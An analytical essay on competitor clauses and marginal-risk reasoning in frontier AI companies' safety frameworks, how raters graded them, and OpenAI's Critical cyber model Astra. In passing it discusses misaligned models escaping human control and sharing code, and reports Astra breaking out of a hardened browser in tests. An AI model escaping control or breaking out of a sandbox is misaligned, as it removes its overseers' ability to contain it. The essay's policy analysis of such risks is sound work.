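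When the share is close to 100%, the case for counting added risk is strong. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI brief critical of the practice, accepts that it seems reasonable at first sight for a company to cut back safeguards that would prevent hardly any attacks.

Critics often reply with an analogy. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. That is true, but the two laboratories are independent dangers and the second adds risk, so the analogy does not address the replacement case.

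Williams and colleagues give a closer analogy. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that protecting the worker would have changed nothing, because he was still exposed in the other four. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Similarly, a company may be responsible for harm done through its model even if the model adds no risk. This is a reason to care about absolute risk that doesn't depend on calculating how much risk a model adds.

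### Which harms one model can replace

Replacement is most plausible when somebody wants help that is already widely available, such as instructions for a known type of weapon or cyberattack. Even then it is rarely complete. According to Williams and colleagues, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker may simply use the most famous model, and somebody who is used to a chatbot may find it too difficult to download and run a model themselves.

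Small gaps of this kind can change the result. Suppose 25% of the company's 3% risk comes from attackers who have never heard of the rival's model, and another 15% of it comes from attackers who could not get that model to run. At most 60% of the company's risk then replaces risk from the rival's model, and the release adds about 1.15 points. If some attackers can do more with both models than with either alone, the total risk could exceed the 6.88% for independent risks.

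A rival's misaligned model adds to the risk that a company's own system will act against its instructions, instead of replacing it. In an example from Williams and colleagues, two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Escaped models might also exchange code and become harder to stop.

*marginal risk is bs* concedes in a footnote that simple sums overstate the added risk, because developers build their models with similar technology and the models may fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, the company's model would go wrong only in years when the rival's did too, and the chance of at least one disaster would stay at 4%, as it does with full replacement.

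But two models that fail together would cause more severe harms, an average of seven over a century (four from the rival's and three from the company's), compared with four under full replacement. A threshold based only on the chance of any severe harm cannot distinguish between these cases. The number of harms would be the same only for a harm so large that it could not happen twice, such as human extinction.

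Theft of model weights is also mostly an added risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and that closed models are on average more capable than those anyone can download. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. A careless rival that offers its model only through a website can still cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a stolen copy.

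The exception is when a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, since a thief would then gain little by stealing the company's weights. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, similarly lets the company adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than "other publicly available models" with weaker security. That wording is too broad for the argument, because it could include models that the public can use through a website but whose weights are private.

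Much of the danger during development comes from theft, insiders and the model itself, so a rival's release does little to replace it. OpenAI already lists two sets of safeguards separately. Those against malicious users include refusals, monitoring and giving access only to trusted users, while those against misaligned models include oversight of what the model does and limits on its permissions. The replacement argument supports loosening only the safeguards against malicious users, but section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework does not separate the two sets.

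A company can have little room under the limit when its risk comes from several sources. If 2 points of the company's 3% come from misuse and 1 point from theft and the model's own behaviour, the company adds 0.96 points, just under the limit, even when all the misuse replaces misuse that would have happened anyway. If a quarter of the misuse would not have happened otherwise, the company adds 1.44 points, which is over the limit.

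### Finding out what a rival's model adds

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because testers can compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. Williams and colleagues agree that this approach is generally sensible. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, which they say is unusual in other industries.

A company that does so has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as the company believes, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of this. A developer may exaggerate its model's abilities in public and may keep some safeguards secret. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to test their own safeguards, let alone a rival's.

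If a company misjudges a rival, it will probably overestimate the rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake leads to weaker protection. The opposite mistakes are possible too, but they would only lead the company to keep safeguards it could have dropped.

Misjudging a rival's risk can have serious consequences. Suppose the rival in the example has monitoring that outsiders don't know about, so its real risk is 0.5%, not 4%. The company reduces its safeguards because it believes attackers have an easier option elsewhere. Its own model is now the easier option, and the total risk rises to around 3%. A third company with a competitor clause could then cite these weaker safeguards as a reason to reduce its own.

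Better methods exist for simpler comparisons, such as between a new AI system and the process it will replace. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make this comparison when nobody knows the correct answers for judging either one. The organisation stops using the old process, so total risk does not rise if the new system is no riskier. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But when a company releases a model that is no more dangerous than its rival's, the rival's model stays in use, so the comparison alone does not show whether total risk has risen.

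### How small additions accumulate

A company can pass a test of added risk every time and still contribute to a large total. If the same rival is at 4% and no release may add more than 1 point, five companies can each release a model that adds 0.9 points, bringing the total to 8.5%. A year later, each can replace its model with a stronger one that adds another 0.9 points to that total, bringing it to 13% without any company breaking the rule.

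A limit of 1% on each model's own risk would have allowed nearly the same total in the first year, because small risks add up under either rule. But it would have ruled out the second round, in which each company's model reached about 1.8%. Under the marginal rule, the second round passes if a company may include its own previous model in the baseline, a question that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* left open in 2024. Excluding the company's own models would only partly solve this, because once every rival's model gives attackers more help, the same help from the company's new model counts as replacing theirs.

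Another weakness, according to *marginal risk is bs*, is that a company can divide a large increase in risk into small ones. In the worked example with independent risks, reducing the safeguards raises the total risk by 2.4 points, from 4.48% to 6.88%. If the company reduces them in three stages, each stage adds 0.8 points and passes. The post suggests that a limit on how fast risk may rise would deal with this, but its author had not seen anyone propose one.

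Companies also respond to each other. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But other companies' risks are partly avoidable if those companies have competitor clauses of their own. Suppose two more companies, also at 0.5%, follow the first to 3%. If all the risks are independent, the total is 12.4%, compared with 5.4% if all three had kept their full safeguards. The first company would have counted only 2.4 points of that increase.

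Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version of this problem, in which one careless developer sets off a race to the bottom, and a gradual one, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The gradual version seems more likely because it needs only ordinary release decisions, while the sudden one requires several companies to use their clauses at once.

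Counting only the risk a model adds can be most lenient when the total risk is highest. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines developers who are each 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first such system to appear decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance it is unsafe. The chance of extinction is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 points because the first two have already made a catastrophe very likely. (The same figure appears in the worked example by coincidence.) The assumptions are extreme, but a company in that position could honestly report a fairly small marginal risk.

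### The choice of baseline

Most recent research on this problem concerns the baseline against which added risk is measured. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It warns that if developers move to the second kind, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which they used, and it recommends that they state their baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the combined risk.

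OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline for its biological weapons threshold but compares against rivals' current models when it judges safeguards. A model that has crossed the threshold may therefore end up with fewer safeguards because competitors have caught up.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly argues that, for cyberattacks, companies should compare models with what people can do without AI, because comparing each model with the last can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the same drift without formal calculation. Each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even as the models become more capable. But a year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. In the worked example, with a total risk of 6.88%, about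 93 years in 100 would pass without severe harm.

Opinion on using marginal risk to judge models with downloadable weights has also become more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness should be judged by marginal risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still presented this as one approach, but warned that marginal risk is complex to estimate and that increases that each seem acceptable can add up to a substantial total.

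A fixed baseline is not right for every purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially useful where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". A company deciding where to spend its safety budget has good reason to ask what attackers can already do, including with other companies' models, and a fixed baseline would not help it answer that. But a fixed baseline is better for setting a limit, because a limit that rises as the danger grows cannot contain it.

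### How the companies' conditions hold up

OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" works well for independent risks. In the worked example, the company would have to recognise that cutting its safeguards adds 2.4 points, and it could go ahead only if it judged that increase too small to be meaningful. The requirement is less effective against gradual increases, because OpenAI does not define "meaningfully" or say that it will measure a series of adjustments from the same starting point. OpenAI also has no duty to consider whether other companies will follow.

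The requirement to announce an adjustment helps with that problem, because outsiders can count the adjustments. It could also make the problem worse, because another company could use an announcement that OpenAI has weakened its safeguards as the evidence it needs to justify weakening its own.

OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. If every company kept its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it was responding to, they could not keep undercutting one another. But the condition sets no minimum level of protection, so they could all drop to just above the level of the least careful developer, and drop again if that developer did.

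The condition also compares safeguards, not risks, so a company with more users or a better model could meet it and still pose the greater danger. In the example, the company could meet the condition at 3% and might still meet it at 5%.

A fixed ceiling would solve this. The company might promise that its model's own risk would never exceed 2%, whatever its rivals did, and apply the test of added risk only below that level. Choosing the figure would be difficult because frameworks lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025). A company could still set a ceiling without a figure, for example by listing safeguards it will never remove. Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections works this way.

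A company that reports only added risk could describe its 3% model as almost harmless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the model's absolute risk if it considered that risk significant. Readers who compared successive Risk Reports might then notice the total rising.

The same version also makes a less prominent promise relevant to gradual increases in risk. Once Anthropic has described its safeguards in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to them do not significantly increase risk. The promise compares Anthropic with its own past practice, so a competitor's carelessness does not weaken it. But it covers only changes to safeguards, and much of the increase in risk is likely to come from more capable models. Anthropic also reviews its changes from one report to the next, so a series of small changes could pass review here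 too.

Neither promise limits the absolute risk. In the worked example, Anthropic could acknowledge a risk of 3%, explain that the model adds little because of what its rivals have released, and proceed if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved. If the figure in the next report were 5%, Anthropic would have to acknowledge that too, but the duty would not require it to stop.

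## How ratings organisations and other observers judged the change

Most observers judged the competitor clauses against standards other than the Seoul pledge. Critics of Anthropic's version 3 nearly always compared it with Anthropic's own earlier policy. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks, used risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power as its standard. The Midas Project did grade companies on the Seoul commitments, but it published its grades in February 2025, two months before OpenAI adopted section 4.3 and a year before version 3. Claims that a company has weakened its commitments usually refer to the company's own policy, and few observers asked whether the company had also broken its Seoul pledge.

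### Grades for keeping the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project assessed whether each of the sixteen original signatories had kept all its promises, and named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that had not. Mistral had published no framework, but Meta had, so the Midas Project must have thought Meta's was incomplete.

The Midas Project (2025), the rater that used the Seoul text as its standard, gave Anthropic the best grade, although the company's competitor footnote had been in force for four months. The grade does not prove that the group examined the footnote and accepted it, but the group evidently did not think it serious enough to put another company ahead. In the same announcement, it credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing serious dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

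The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, one of ten under "information sharing". The institute describes it as a measure of adherence to pledges "to develop safety frameworks", and the description does not mention the promise to halt.

The institute gave its reviewers a table summarising each company's rules on safeguards. Mistral's column paraphrases paragraph IV of the pledge, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all, but only because Mistral has no framework of its own to summarise. The institute supplied the European Union's code of practice and American state laws as context for judging all the companies. Reviewers could have compared Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules with the pledge in the same table, but the institute did not ask them to.

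METR compares frameworks without scoring them. In its December 2025 survey, it found that six signatories had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. The two findings are compatible, because METR recorded whether a condition existed, while the institute's reviewers considered how firm it was. For example, OpenAI's competitor clause was already in force when METR counted the company among the six.

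### Scores based on general risk-management practice

The most detailed rating is SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate scores, each with a written justification. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

- identifying risks;
- analysing and evaluating them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable;
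- treating them, meaning safeguards and monitoring;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% if it addresses the point partially, 50% for a moderate treatment and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. SaferAI then takes weighted averages. The results were:

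| Company | Identifying | Analysing and evaluating | Treating | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
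| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose an ambitious benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied the best passage from any competitor's framework on each criterion would still score only 54%. Anthropic's 34% therefore does not measure the share of its Seoul promises that it kept. SaferAI selected these twelve companies because they had fulfilled their commitment to publish a framework, whatever its quality.

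SaferAI's dimension for analysing and evaluating risks is the closest to the Seoul pledge. SaferAI thinks a company should define the maximum risk it will accept, say in advance which safeguards each level of danger requires, and pause if it cannot provide them. This is very similar to the process in paragraphs II to IV of the commitments.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in a way outsiders could check. SaferAI's criticism is about risk management, but it is also relevant to the Seoul text, which requires that someone be able to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. A framework could fail to meet this requirement even if it had no competitor clause.

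SaferAI discusses the clauses in a passage on how much discretion companies keep, and shares the concern that one company's lower standards lower the baseline for the rest. It cites Google DeepMind's comparisons with "widely available" models, a Meta threshold that applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and Anthropic's footnote. It also reports the Frontier Model Forum's opposing view that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. SaferAI concludes that companies may need some way to coordinate. It warns about where the clauses could lead but does not claim that any company has broken a promise by writing one.

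### Whether a clause changed a score

SaferAI reports one case in which wording about competitors contributed to a lower score. Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025, during the study, and SaferAI lowered the company's score for defining acceptable risk. According to SaferAI, the new version allowed the company to justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with what competitors had already released. Version 2.0 had no such provision, although it let the company make its adoption of safeguards depend on what others did.

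It is impossible to tell how much of the reduction was due to the clause, because SaferAI also marked Google DeepMind down on the same criterion for making several capability thresholds vaguer. One threshold had referred to roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but now refers only to "historical rates".

OpenAI's clause had little visible effect on its rating from SaferAI. SaferAI scored the framework with the clause, Section 4.3, included, and OpenAI still came first in analysing and evaluating risks, with 28%. The clause could hardly have changed OpenAI's overall position. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so even a zero in that dimension would have lowered OpenAI's overall score by 7 points to 26%, which would still have placed it second.

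Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best scores from SaferAI, even though their competitor clauses were among the most explicit. This is probably because SaferAI rewards detail, and a company that writes a detailed framework is more likely to spell out its exceptions. A vague framework may leave a company just as much room to follow competitors without an explicit clause.

SaferAI finished scoring before Anthropic released version 3, so the scores in the study apply to version 2.2. SaferAI has since updated its public ranking, in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the study's method, version 3 would probably lose points for dropping the commitment to pause and might gain some for the Risk Reports and outside reviews. Because the dimensions have equal weight, an 8-point gain in governance would cancel an 8-point loss in analysing and evaluating risks, so Anthropic could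 drop the rule closest to the Seoul pledge and keep the same overall score.

Something similar happened in the AI Safety Index. For that index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Their evidence on Anthropic included version 3.2 of its policy. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. The companies with published frameworks received these grades:

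| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

The other four companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) have no published framework, and none scored above D- overall. The December edition covered eight companies and, as Fortune (2025) reported, also had few grades above C.

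Between the two editions, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, yet its overall grade stayed the same and its framework received the best grade. Meta's overall grade rose even though the reviewers thought it had retreated on pausing. OpenAI's grade fell, but its competitor clause is unlikely to be the reason, because it was already in force at the time of the December edition. Rounding may also explain part of the drop. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute gives the grade as C+ in one sentence and C in its tables.

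One change to a framework can move a company's overall grade only slightly. If the reviewers had marked Anthropic's framework a full letter lower, at C-, the company's overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.5, still the highest of the nine. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether version 3 lowered Anthropic's score and its new Risk Reports offset the drop.

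### Companies measured against their own earlier promises

The reviewers' written comments were much harsher than the grades. One of the index's main findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. The finding compares the companies' frameworks with their earlier ones and does not mention Seoul.

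The best-known criticism may come from a single reviewer. In its chapter on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer as saying that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary attributes the phrase to "reviewers" and applies it to all four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) then attributed the view to the whole panel. Other reviewers may well have agreed, but the published comments show only that one of the seven wrote it.

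The evidence for the reviewer's claim is mixed. Google DeepMind and Meta both published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, less than two months after version 3, which is consistent with the claim. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse. But OpenAI's clause is ten months older than version 3, and SaferAI found that Google DeepMind weakened its framework in September 2025. Other companies had therefore begun to retreat before Anthropic did, and the institute cites no statement by another company that it was following Anthropic's example.

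The institute asks Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" in version 3 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. None of its four recommendations to OpenAI concerns section 4.3, though one asks the company to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Perhaps the institute considers it worse to drop a promise than to add an exception.

Its reviewers also worked from an imperfect summary of OpenAI's clause. In the summary, the first condition is that overall risk "does not increase", which leaves out "meaningfully" and makes the clause look stricter than it is. The summary also omits OpenAI's duty to confirm what the rival has done, which makes the clause look looser. These errors are small, but a reviewer who had only the summary would have judged a slightly different rule from the one OpenAI wrote.

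Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had criticised OpenAI's clause the day after it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), quotes him as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the companies of racing to build uncontrollable AI systems while admitting how dangerous these could be. He was judging the direction of the industry and did not compare the clause with any text.

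Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told the same reporters that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". He, too, expected a race to the bottom, and he judged OpenAI against its own past promises, accusing it of eroding "everything they once promised". The article quotes the clause as a single sentence from OpenAI's announcement, without the three conditions in section 4.3. Neither man's remarks show whether he had considered those conditions.

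A third quotation in the article comes from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was objecting that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He was not commenting on the competitor clause.

News coverage of version 3 in February 2026, like the index, judged Anthropic against its own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost all mainstream outlets described the change as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The Wall Street Journal, for instance, wrote that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments" because of competitive pressure. Mowshowitz thinks this coverage oversimplified the matter but was not wrong.

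thezvi concluded that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". The policy always said that the company could revise it, so he based much of his case on what employees told people about it. His clearest example is an exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee. The critic had complained that an earlier version did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the document. After version 3 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. thezvi was unconvinced, because he thought an ordinary reader would have understood the original reply as a promise.

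Ruben Bloom, whom thezvi quotes, describes an earlier case of the same kind. In 2022, Anthropic employees told him the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later pushed it, and its supporters then pointed to the safety policy as the reason to trust the company.

These accounts are good evidence that people had reason to feel misled, but they do not help much in judging whether Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge. An employee's assurance about Anthropic's policy cannot change what the signatories agreed in paragraph IV. Conversely, a company could keep every promise in its own framework and still break the pledge because the framework was too weak from the start.

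thezvi describes the change in two ways that do not quite agree. He first writes that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back unsafe models "if someone else did it first". That is closer to the 2024 footnote. Later in the post he compares the two versions and puts the difference more accurately. Under version 3, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold, even when the added risk is not small. A reader who remembered only the first description would underestimate how much the policy had changed.

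### Credit for candour

Several critics praised the companies for being open. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, and thinks breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later would have, particularly just before a release. He still thinks a company that admits to breaking a promise, even for good reasons, should expect people to trust it less.

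Oliver Habryka, who had often questioned Anthropic employees about the policy, takes a similar position. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published, so Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its promise. On this view, the argument that pausing alone would do no good and the complaint about broken promises can both be correct. Much of the public dispute over version 3 was between people making the first point and people making the second.

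thezvi also quotes a defence from the researcher known as davidad, who thought voluntary commitments to slow down made sense in 2024, when they might have been small steps towards an agreement between countries. He no longer considers such an agreement plausible, and he thinks Anthropic was right to change course. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed this, adding that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by now. Neither man mentions Seoul, but the argument applies to it directly, since the companies made the Seoul pledge in 2024 at a summit between governments.

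SaferAI credited Anthropic specifically for explaining its changes. It had found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without a change log or clear justification, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a considered revision from a retreat. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasoning for version 3, which SaferAI took as proof that other companies could do the same.

SaferAI confirmed that Anthropic had published its reasons for the change, as the update sentence in the Seoul commitments calls for. This is the closest any rater came to finding in Anthropic's favour under those commitments. SaferAI did not consider whether the sentence permits a change as large as dropping the commitment to pause. Judged by whether reasons were published, the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind look worse than Anthropic's version 3, although they attracted far less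 attention.

OpenAI also received some credit in April 2025. Adler was "overall happy" to see the framework updated and pointed out that nobody had strictly required the update. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told Goldman and Kahn that it is useful for companies to share their thinking about risk openly. But she worried that companies were dropping risks from their frameworks just as their systems came close to posing them.

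In a follow-up post on the details of version 3, thezvi identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle, and Anthropic's openness about this does not make the policy less flexible. He expects Anthropic to go ahead in nearly all circumstances, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which is a step towards such a pause but probably too short to count as one.

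### How far the raters agree, and their own interests

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent rankings would be, because the institute's chapter on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but they worked partly from the evidence behind SaferAI's assessment, which SaferAI supplied.

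The raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's wording left more to its discretion. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. AI Lab Watch, which rates research and other conduct as well as frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes such differences to what each rater chose to assess. A company can write a fairly specific policy and do little else, or do valuable safety research under a vague one.

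Some of the raters also have causes or connections of their own. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. When the index came out, Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Companies get credit on two of the 37 indicators for supporting positions or activities close to the institute's own. One is for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and the other is for answering the institute's survey. Neither indicator is about competitor clauses, but both are reasons not to treat the overall grade as a neutral measure of safety.

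Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third of the twelve. Readers can check the published reasons for each of G42's scores, but the framework was bound to suit SaferAI's criteria better than one written without its advice. The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog rather than an academic rater. Anthropic's defenders have interests too, since Bowman and Karnofsky work for the company and Karnofsky led the rewrite.

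The criticisms could still be right, since the main facts behind them are in the companies' own documents and Anthropic agrees that it dropped the commitment. The raters' outlook matters more for how serious they think the change is.

### What a score can show about conduct

All these ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. SaferAI took the frameworks at face value and scored whether they describe a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get full marks for having capability thresholds even if it set them so high that no model would cross them until it was already dangerous. The Future of Life Institute draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports and tests of models, but it cannot verify most of the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

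A written promise may also be easier to make when a company doesn't expect to have to keep it. SaferAI found that 16 of its 65 best scores came from companies outside the five it considers the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leading companies might learn from these examples, but SaferAI suggests one possible explanation is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to act on what they have written. The same doubt applies to halting conditions, because a company far behind the frontier can promise to stop at a dangerous threshold without much risk of reaching it soon.

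A rating can also be too low. SaferAI accepts that a company with strong internal practices and a brief framework would score badly. A rater who marked a company down for its competitor clause would be judging the document correctly, but the result would be unfair if the company never intended to use the clause.

xAI shows how far the documents and the conduct can diverge. It promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results in tests of hacking ability exceeded them, according to AI Lab Watch. When xAI published the final version of the framework in August, those thresholds were gone. Whether this broke the Seoul pledge depends on whether thresholds in a draft count as "pre-defined" and on how well xAI had protected the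 model. xAI did not need a competitor clause to do any of it, and a rater who read only the final framework would not have known that the model had crossed a threshold.

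## Whether a clause has been used and who could enforce the pledge

As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI has not announced any adjustment under section 4.3 of its framework, and Anthropic is not known to have justified a decision by citing rivals' weaker safeguards.

The silence is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has made no adjustment, because its framework requires it to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which discloses such reasoning in Risk Reports published every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July. The next report was due between November and February, so the public may not yet know the full reasoning behind Anthropic's autumn decisions.

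A company can also get much the same result without using its clause, by considering rivals' models in an ordinary safety decision, finding that its own model's risk is low, or changing the threshold. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects them to be careful with a model that is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both made good release decisions so far.

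### OpenAI's first Critical model

The closest thing to a test came in summer 2026 with OpenAI's model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

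A model is Critical in this area if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its finding on automated tests and expert assessments, in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

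Once a model is Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards (the halt rule), and to have sufficient safeguards in place during development.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the requirement for sufficient safeguards but did not mention the halt rule. It wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release" and judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

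The halt rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards, not build or test them first. A defender of OpenAI could treat the section of *Path to Astra* on safeguards for Critical capabilities as that specification. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These are goals more than a standard, since OpenAI did not state how robust or how quick the safeguards had to be.

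### Whether development halted

Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule depends partly on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from 1 September, there was no gap, because OpenAI published its requirements that day. But OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that practice, the rule would have applied to Astra from 7 August.

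On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. Some training and testing of Astra already met them, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI could therefore have been developing a possibly Critical model without a defined standard for at most 11 days, and possibly not at all.

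OpenAI seems to have applied something like the halt rule to each piece of work separately. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards until the work complied. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

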